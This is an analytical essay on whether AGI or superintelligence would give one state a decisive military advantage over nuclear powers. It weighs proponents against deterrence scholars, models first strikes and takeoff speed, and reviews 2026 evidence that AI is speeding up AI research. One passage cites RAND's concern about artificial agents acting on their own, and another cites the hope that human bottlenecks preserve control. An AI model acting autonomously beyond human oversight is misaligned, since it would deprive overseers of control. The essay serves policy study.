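# Would AGI give one state a decisive military advantage? Where defense scholars and proponents disagree

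## The claim of decisive advantage and the reply from defense studies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Since about 2024, some AI researchers and strategists (the proponents) have argued that the first state to build it could plausibly overpower every other state, including nuclear-armed ones. Scholars of war and deterrence (the skeptics) have mostly replied that this is unlikely. They disagree more about how armed force works than about computers, especially about what a weaker state with nuclear weapons can still do to a stronger one.

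The argument has reached governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. There may be little time to settle the matter. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published in the trade publication Defense One, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. If the proponents are right, a state that comes second may lose its independence, and desperate measures to avoid that begin to look reasonable. But states that race to AGI also run great risks, and they would be doing so for a much smaller advantage than proponents claim if the skeptics are right.

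### Three claims under one phrase

The boldest military claims concern superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, rather than AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the AI race, Katzke and Futerman (2024) focus on superintelligence because it offers the clearest case for a military advantage. They point out that with AGI, a state might gain more by spreading the technology through its economy than by having built it first. So anyone who says that AGI would let its first owner dominate the world is usually also assuming that AGI would take over AI research and soon produce something much better than itself.

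Skeptics tend to use the terms more loosely. The political scientist James Fearon wrote one of the fullest replies to the proponents as a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He deliberately uses "AGI" to cover everything from current language models to superintelligence, so that he can answer claims about any of them.

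A decisive advantage is a lead that lets one state impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers, without suffering more harm than it is willing to accept. The literature often calls this a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), the term under which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects the proponents' statements. Some definitions are stricter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, borrows one that also requires the leading state to be able to keep its position indefinitely. Even the milder definition is hard to meet, mostly because of the limit on harm. A state that could win a war but would lose several of its own cities has no decisive advantage unless its leaders would accept that loss.

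People conflate three claims here. The weakest is that AGI would give an army an edge on the battlefield through better targeting, faster decisions and coordinated drones. Hardly anyone denies this. A stronger claim is that the leading state could dominate its rivals in everything short of nuclear war. The strongest is that it could dictate terms to a nuclear power on matters of survival.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives names to the two larger claims. With "subnuclear dominance", a state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear deterrent stays intact and they can still destroy its cities. The paper's examples of weapons that could provide this dominance are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly"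 upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to the owner's will. A state would need different weapons for this, such as sensors that expose submarines in a "transparent ocean", or a missile shield that stops the other side from striking back.

### The proponents' case

The best-known argument that AGI would give one state a decisive military advantage comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and that a state that set them to military research could make a century of progress in less than a decade. Robots would then take over physical work. Economic growth might reach tens of percent a year, and robot factories would multiply until the leading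 state could field millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

With better weapons and far more of them, the leading state could attack a rival's nuclear forces. Improved sensors would find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage weapons before launch, and thousands of interceptors would target each missile that was still launched. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improves fast enough.

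He is more confident about some steps of the argument than others. He states flatly that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, but says it only "seems likely" that the advantage would be enough to destroy a nuclear deterrent preemptively, and "plausible" that a lead of a few months would suffice. He also concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow progress. His main example, the American-led rout of Iraq in 1991, shows superior weapons defeating an enemy that had no nuclear weapons, so it supports the claim about battlefields and perhaps the claim about subnuclear dominance.

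Hendrycks and colleagues put the case more cautiously, nearly always with "may" or "could". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his coauthors are Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They see superintelligence less as a weapon than as a way to speed up all later military invention, so no list of particular weapons can cover the whole danger. Their own list ends with "unknown unknowns". *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) restates the nuclear part of the argument. Military planners have long considered a nuclear attack on an enemy's nuclear forces. A successful preemptive attack of that kind could start and finish a great-power war within hours, and a large lead in AI might make one possible.

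Someone can believe that AGI would give a state a decisive military advantage without supporting a race to build it. Aschenbrenner does want the United States to win, with a lead large enough that it can give up some of it for safety. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that rivals would sabotage any project that came close to a monopoly, by cyberattack or by bombing data centers, and they hope that this shared threat will hold everyone back. Katzke and Futerman accept the military premise but use it to argue against racing, because if superintelligence would give its owner such power, a rival has strong reason to attack before the project is finished.

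### Why retaliation deters a stronger state

Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they removed this requirement, not simply because of the size of the explosion. Even a state that is losing a war can use them to destroy the winner's cities. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that this threat was central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

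The threat of nuclear retaliation works only if the weapons can survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. If a state lacks it, an enemy that fears its weapons has a reason to destroy them before they can be used. If both sides have it, whichever strikes first will be devastated in return.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote on this question for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, they explained how countries protect their nuclear launchers. The United States keeps a "triad" of land-based intercontinental missiles, missiles aboard nuclear-powered submarines, and bombers. Concrete silos protect the land missiles, submarines hide in deep water, and bombers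 can take off before incoming warheads land. An attacker therefore has to solve several different problems at once. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks.

North Korea, the example Fearon returns to, shows most clearly what this does for a weak state. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, about a fourteenth of the United States' and a fiftieth of China's, and its economy is tiny beside any of theirs. Yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the Kim family has kept the bomb despite American superiority in warheads, tanks and money. A small nuclear state can therefore hold out against much richer ones. It is harder to say how much of that is due to the bomb, because North Korea also survived for half a century before its first nuclear test, with an ally in Beijing and, as Fearon mentions in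 a note, with Seoul within range of its conventional weapons.

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful party tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may bid higher if it cares more about the outcome. A nuclear state can therefore credibly threaten catastrophe to protect its own survival, but much less credibly to protect a fishing ground or a distant client state, so a stronger rival can keep pressing it over those lesser interests.

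A little algebra shows how demanding a first strike is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory paper of 2025 about the race to AGI, sets out the nuclear case for comparison. Let V be the value of victory, π the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal before it can reply, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I what the attempt costs whatever happens. The attacker breaks even when

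πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so the strike pays only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Leave I aside for simplicity. With an even chance of success, victory must be worth more than the whole of the damage risked. At 90 percent it must be worth a ninth of that damage, and at 99 percent about a hundredth. When D is the loss of a country's great cities, even a ninth of it outweighs almost anything states ordinarily fight over.

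The same formula shows why the proponents' worry has some basis. If AI could push π very near to 1, and if the prize were dominating the world or escaping domination by another state, the formula could favor attack. The model allows only total success or total failure, so it leaves out the case where a few missiles get through. In its analysis of the AGI race itself, however, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state to have AGI dominates the other absolutely and faces no credible second strike. Its conclusions about racing therefore depend on an assumption that the skeptics reject.

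### What the skeptics say

Most skeptics' arguments do not depend on AI falling short. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) says that, as a scholar of war, he cannot confidently judge how likely AGI is to come soon, and instead asks what it would do if it came. Fearon makes the same concession about superintelligence.

Fearon argues that AGI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only if it enabled a strike that disarms a nuclear rival or a defense that stops nearly everything the rival sends. He thinks neither is likely, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation nobody can rehearse, and a threatened state can respond with decoys, hidden weapons and other means of delivery, often without AGI of its own. Near the beginning he calls such a reversal "not likely", and by the conclusion he writes that AGI "will not"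 bring it about, but his arguments support only the milder claim.

He acknowledges one exception, an AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders or officers. Such an AI would defeat any deterrent, and he has no answer to it. But he objects to arguments that assume AI could have any power the laws of physics allow, because if people can always assume another invention, no precaution makes sense and there is little left to discuss. He calls such arguments "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

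That complaint about method is fair, but it does not show that the further invention will not be made. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. However, ignorance of what superintelligence might invent does not justify Aschenbrenner's certainty that a war would be "no contest".

Weisiger accepts that AGI would bring real military gains but thinks people overrate them. He argues that armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence could only pick the best available gamble and would still lose a good part of the time. Speed also helps less than one might expect. Each side will make a priority of attacking any system that gives the other an edge, so a force that fights at machine speed will need constant replacements, and the rate of resupply will limit what it can do. A proponent would object that Aschenbrenner's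 robot factories are meant to remove that limit. Weisiger's last argument, which doesn't depend on production, is that a state can win a war and still not get its way afterwards, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, the state that owned it could become unrivaled in its power to threaten and dominate. To that extent they agree with Aschenbrenner. But they doubt that AI will undermine deterrence, because a state would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, cut the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defenses good enough to make retaliation an empty threat. They expect rivals to counter each attempt. They allow, however, that AI might go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, and Lalwani says this could really change the calculation.

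### Five links

Taken apart, the proponents' argument needs five things to hold.

1. Research speeds up sharply. AI must produce military inventions much faster than people do, and faster than rivals can follow.
2. Designs become fielded systems. Someone has to build the weapons in quantity, test them and train forces to use them.
3. The leader neutralizes or bypasses nuclear retaliation. It might destroy the weapons, block the order to fire, intercept the missiles, or find some form of pressure against which nuclear threats are useless.
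4. The lead lasts long enough. Rivals must not catch up, steal the technology, field a counter or wreck the project before the leader can exploit it.
5. Leaders can and will use the advantage. They must trust a capability that they cannot try out beforehand, accept the remaining risk, and turn military success into obedience.

In Katzke and Futerman's shorter list, superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it produces an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermines existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. If improvement were gradual, other states could keep up by building their own systems. If they could see early where a project was heading, they could intervene to stop it. The speed condition therefore covers most of the links on research, fielding and the lead. The list omits the last link, which matters because Winter-Levy and Lalwani's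 doubts are partly about presidents, who would still have to believe a report that an AI had located every Chinese warhead.

The five steps in the argument for decisive advantage are not independent. AI that speeds up research enough might also design the factories, lengthen the lead and find new ways around a deterrent, so someone who is confident about research has some reason to be more confident about the rest. The chance that all five steps hold may therefore be higher than the roughly one in three that would result if each had an independent four-in-five chance. This may be why proponents spend so much effort on the pace of AI progress, while skeptics focus on retaliation and politics. An attacker could also combine several ways of overcoming a nuclear deterrent.

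Smaller claims about military advantage can hold even if one step in the argument for decisive advantage fails. A state that sped up research and filled its arsenals but could not escape nuclear retaliation would still have a great advantage over every country without nuclear weapons, and over nuclear powers in disputes those powers do not consider vital. Fearon likewise allows that early users of AGI might seize or hold marginal territory.

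Historical analogies influence what each side expects at every step of the argument, though they are not a step themselves. Aschenbrenner is thinking of the Gulf War, and Weisiger of the long failures that followed later American victories.

### Positions in between

Several analysts take neither side. In Senate testimony in March 2025, Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND listed five problems AGI could cause, drawing on *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper he had written with Joel Predd that February. AGI might suddenly yield a decisive "wonder weapon", shift the global balance of power, help nonexperts make weapons of mass destruction, or give rise to artificial agents that act on their own. The pursuit of AGI could also make the world less stable before any of this happened.

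Mitre says only that wonder weapons "might" come. The one he describes is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the enemy unable to answer with a cyberattack, which falls short of disarming a nuclear power. On the balance of power, he notes that adopting a military technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the winner of the race takes everything. Fearon considers the same list and thinks wonder weapons and a shift in global power are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attack. He would give more attention to weapons in the hands of nonexperts and, to some extent, to instability.

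*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a 2025 paper on the future of American defense, distinguishes scenarios in which deterrence still works from those in which it does not. It leaves open whether any credible change to current nuclear forces would protect them from weaknesses that AI might find, and recommends a wide variety of means of attack as the safer choice. Patell and Guest are closer to the skeptics. They write that it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible, because the expected harm from retaliation would have to fall below what a government regards as unacceptable, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions.

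Skeptics of decisive advantage still take the idea seriously, because a rival may believe it. A government that expects to lose its independence might think a preventive attack worth the risk of nuclear war, even if its fears are technically unfounded. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that in a crisis, even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack. Patell and Guest see some hope in the rival's uncertainty. The rival cannot be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states, so modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

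## Takeoff speed against the time rivals need to respond

The countermeasures Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely on take time. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that their argument assumes AI progress slow enough for the other side to build a defense. Their case therefore depends on whether threatened states can adapt as fast as AI progress turns into military advantage.

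Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Adaptation time is how long a threatened state needs to notice a new capability and field a counter to it. It varies enormously with the counter. One of Winter-Levy's examples is a decoy that plays recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A navy might field such decoys within months, and an army might scatter its missile trucks even sooner. A new class of submarine takes a decade or more to field.

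### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose AI lets the leading state do military research at 10 times the old pace, and its rival reaches each stage six months later. The rival is then behind by what used to be five years of progress. If research ran at only twice the old pace, the same six months would equal one year of progress. Aschenbrenner forecasts a century of military progress in less than a decade, which implies a pace a little over 10 times the old one. This is why he thinks a lead of months might be decisive.

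But those five years are years of research, while the rival adapts in ordinary calendar time. Let R be the research that a weapon needs at the old pace, m the multiple by which AI speeds up that research, F the time to build and field the weapon, and A the rival's adaptation time, with every clock starting when the leader's program starts. The weapon is ready after R/m + F, so the leader gains a period of advantage only if

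R/m + F < A.

If a weapon needs five years of research at the old pace, m is 10, and building it takes no time, the weapon is ready in six months. A rival that can notice the program and deploy decoys within four months is never exposed, but a rival whose only answer is a new submarine twelve years away is exposed for eleven and a half years. If building takes two years instead, the weapon is ready after two and a half years, and raising m from 10 to 100 would bring that forward by only about five months.

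A depends on the quickest counter that works, so the long life of a submarine program does not by itself make a navy vulnerable. The proponents' argument requires at least one invention that has no quick counter, while the skeptics' argument requires a quick counter to every invention, or at least to enough of them that some weapons survive.

In *AI and International Security*, which OpenAI published in February, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the slow programs fall far behind. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing run ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry part of its nuclear arsenal. Before the last of them first deploys, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond where planners would have expected it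 to be when that boat retired. They write that nobody has institutions or experience suited to a century of military science every decade.

They present this as an illustration and avoid forecasting dates. The example also speeds up only one side of the contest. An AI that improves sensors could presumably improve decoys and make hulls quieter too, and sensors would still have to be built and installed on the seabed, however fast the science advanced. Still, the example shows a weakness in forecasts stated in calendar years. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. If any part of that forecast assumes research at today's pace, a tenfold speedup would fit 20 years of research into two.

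### How automated research could feed on itself

The usual explanation of how research could become ten times faster goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Salvaggio (2026) quotes at the start of a critical essay, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". People now call the process recursive self-improvement. In the version that matters most for takeoff speed, AI systems improve the software that makes AI and run the better software on the same chips.

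Whether this accelerates or peters out depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Researchers summarize that with a number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as capable. If r is one half, cumulative research has to quadruple for capability to double.

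Suppose now that AI does the research, and that effort rises in step with capability. Each doubling of capability needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it, but the AI gets through research twice as fast. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. When r is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. Above 1 they come faster and faster, and below 1 they slow down. Small differences in r have large effects, as can be seen by supposing that the first doubling takes six months and asking how long ten doublings, or a gain of about a thousandfold, would take.

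| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 12 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | about 1 year 8 months |

Nobody outside the AI companies can estimate r with much confidence. The common method, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing a given result needs each year) by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. All the numbers in the paper are invented. Davidson, who writes for the research organization Forethought, asks companies to publish the real ones so that others can judge whether a software intelligence explosion is likely.

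The available evidence is consistent with r being above or below 1. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold in six years, and r was above 1 only if research inputs grew by less than about 88 percent a year. Davidson mentions rumors of tenfold gains each year inside companies. At that rate, r would be above 1 unless inputs also grew at least tenfold a year. The small-scale experiment misses secret methods and methods that pay off only in large models, and the rumors are unconfirmed.

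Limited computing power is the most serious objection to this model. Some methods help large models far more than small ones, and companies have usually applied new methods with much more computing power than they had when they discovered them. This makes the methods look better than they would have on a fixed stock of chips. The stock would be nearly fixed during a software explosion, so past data overstate r. Davidson accepts the point but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare models only months apart. In one of his invented examples, the correction reduces the yearly efficiency gain from a little over 3 times to 2.5 times, which would lower r by about a quarter. That reduction would matter little if r were 2, but it would prevent an explosion if r were 1.2.

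Fixed computing power also weakens the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to capability, because twice as many AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for experiments. If doubling capability raised useful research effort by only 50%, r would have to exceed about 1.7 for progress to speed up.

Experiments also take time. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs last three to four months. If each round of improvement needed a new model trained from scratch at that scale, there could be only three or four rounds a year, however fast the AI thinks. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for further training to turn them into an AI better than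 any human researcher.

The value of r already accounts for diminishing returns, but it will probably fall as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run. A constant r above 1 would produce infinite capability in finite time, which is impossible, so the realistic possibility is a burst of rapid progress that eventually ends. That burst may still be enough for a decisive military advantage if, before the rival has reacted, it puts one state ahead by what would have taken several years at the earlier pace.

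### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

The most direct evidence that some feedback has begun comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team reviewed results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Growth in computing power does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

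Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone. By the earlier calculation, a six-month lead would then be worth about ten months of AI research at the old pace, far short of five years. The speedup is still larger than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

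The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

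A one-time benefit from reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, fits the public data about as well as feedback from AI assistance does. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump only in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025. After a one-time benefit, progress would continue at a faster but steady rate, whereas feedback should keep accelerating it, and a year of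 data can hardly distinguish the two.

Studies of individual researchers give higher figures. In a July discussion of measuring AI agents, METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold from Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model and about twofold from METR's own research, but warns against relying on either. People judge their own productivity badly, and a proper experiment would have to take AI away from some of them. In another entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies each researcher's productivity has more than doubled. An eightfold rise in code that yields a two- or threefold gain in productivity, and perhaps a 1.7-fold gain in the pace of progress, is roughly what one would expect if other parts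 of the work now limit the pace.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

A steeper curve appeared in November. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it to reason and follow instructions. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of this measure. He argues that most other methods only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor.

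overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that would be feedback of just the kind the model describes.

In METR's analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

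This does not mean that research is running seven times faster, partly because the baseline was so slow that any recovery would look dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training made the models much more capable. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, since OpenAI used a small test set and changed how its models split text into pieces. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

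gw attributes most of the drop to ordinary causes, but admits this is a guess from public information. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and trained on computing power it had not been able to use well before. This explanation doesn't require AI systems to have contributed to the research, and it implies that the fast drop should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

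Loss is also an incomplete guide to what models can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, made the same point about reinforcement learning. In 2026, OpenAI's loss data show a break that does not appear in two broad capability indexes. METR hypothesized in a December 5 note that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll,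 2026).

The loss data are good evidence that pretraining improved quickly at one company in 2026, but weak evidence about r, because they do not separate AI's contribution from the effects of human research and more computing power.

### How long a takeoff could go unnoticed

The time rivals need to respond includes the time they take to notice an acceleration, and the 2026 evidence suggests they could notice late. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably conclude that, apart from one jump, progress had kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear once METR included unreleased models. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. A foreign government without spies in the company would have known little more than the public, and would have learned of the acceleration about a year after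 it began in late 2025.

An agreement to slow AI development could make a later jump in capability more sudden. Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits on loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Larsen and colleagues favor such a limit on balance, but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If a company then broke the limit, or someone stole the algorithms, capability could quickly jump most of the way back to its former trend. A threatened state would have had more time to prepare before the jump but less warning of it.

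### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two works published in April 2025 present opposing views on takeoff speed. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, rather than to a separate species. In November 2025, both groups described their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

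Both groups expect bottlenecks to keep research from accelerating dramatically until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Before then, when AI automates one part of the work, another part will still limit overall progress. Both groups also agree that strong AGI within a decade would be far from normal, that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for one.

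The disagreement is about what happens once AI can do all of AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will then overcome the remaining obstacles quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because it requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace of development. They doubt that a company's internal efforts can keep improving capability once further progress depends on experience from outside the company. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

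Both groups thought that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's models were already producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026. Because mathematics needs no laboratory, this is stronger evidence against the forecast of slow progress in reasoning than against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the outside world.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75 percent in July. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can replace a company's human programmers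 from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again in August.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasters' minds much more. In the November update by Lifland and colleagues, all of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had until then put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50 percent. They calculate that the speedup due to AI is five months ahead of their original scenario. Much of the revision depends on METR's estimate, so the forecast loses a good part of its support if Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time gain.

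Narayanan responds to this argument in a note on Anthropic's chart of how much of the company's work AI now does. He argues that automating a task, automating a whole process, and making faster progress are different things, and that none of them amounts to an intelligence explosion. He cites software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need people and ship products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI. He accepts that AI may soon overcome its weaknesses in creativity and judgment, but thinks a human bottleneck would remain and would help people keep control.

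Data from inside other companies support his view that progress is uneven. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that benchmark trends imply AI can complete with what OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam's reconstruction of the benchmark trend for September gives tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its real research tasks, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Even a large gap is compatible with METR's finding, because AI that reliably does only short tasks can still speed up a team that assigns it thousands of them.

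### From AI research to weapons research

All these measurements concern software, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies mostly on tasks with clear answers, and Pruet and colleagues observe that recent advances have favored problems with definite right and wrong answers, such as mathematics. A weapons designer also needs prototypes and trials. An undersea sensor, for example, needs trials at sea in different weather and against submarines that are trying to hide.

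The cost of this is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of a research program's time that goes to physical work AI cannot speed up, and let AI do everything else m times faster. The whole program then runs

1 ÷ (p + (1 − p)/m)

times faster. Suppose m is 10. If physical work takes half the time, the program runs 1.8 times faster, and a six-month lead is worth about 11 months of old-pace research. If physical work takes a fifth of the time, the program runs 3.6 times faster and the lead is worth about 21 months. Even infinitely fast thinking would speed up this second program only fivefold. The tenfold speedup in undersea sensing therefore assumes that no more than a tenth of the work must wait for the sea.

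A proponent can answer that p is not fixed. AI might simulate the ocean well enough to replace many trials, choose better experiments, or run many at once, and robots could eventually take over the physical work too. That is a reasonable hope for fields that already have good data, but a weaker one for weapons meant to find or fool an enemy, because simulations rely on assumptions about the enemy's equipment, which the enemy can change. None of the 2026 studies measures p for any weapon, and Pruet and colleagues list when and how AI will speed up militarily important science among the main unknowns.

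Armed forces also have to learn to use what researchers give them. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mostly on assimilation, and compared an unprepared military to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The need to assimilate new technology delays both defender and attacker, so it lengthens both A and F. But the defender may need to adopt only a decoy or a new patrol routine, while an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to make a whole new system work on the first day.

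Most of these delays don't apply to cyberweapons. An AI can write an attack, test it on copies of the target's software and revise it within hours, so p may be close to zero and F very short. Defenders can find and repair flaws similarly fast if they have comparable AI and their systems are easy to update. But military networks are often hard to update, and a rival six months behind in AI might learn of a flaw only when someone uses it.

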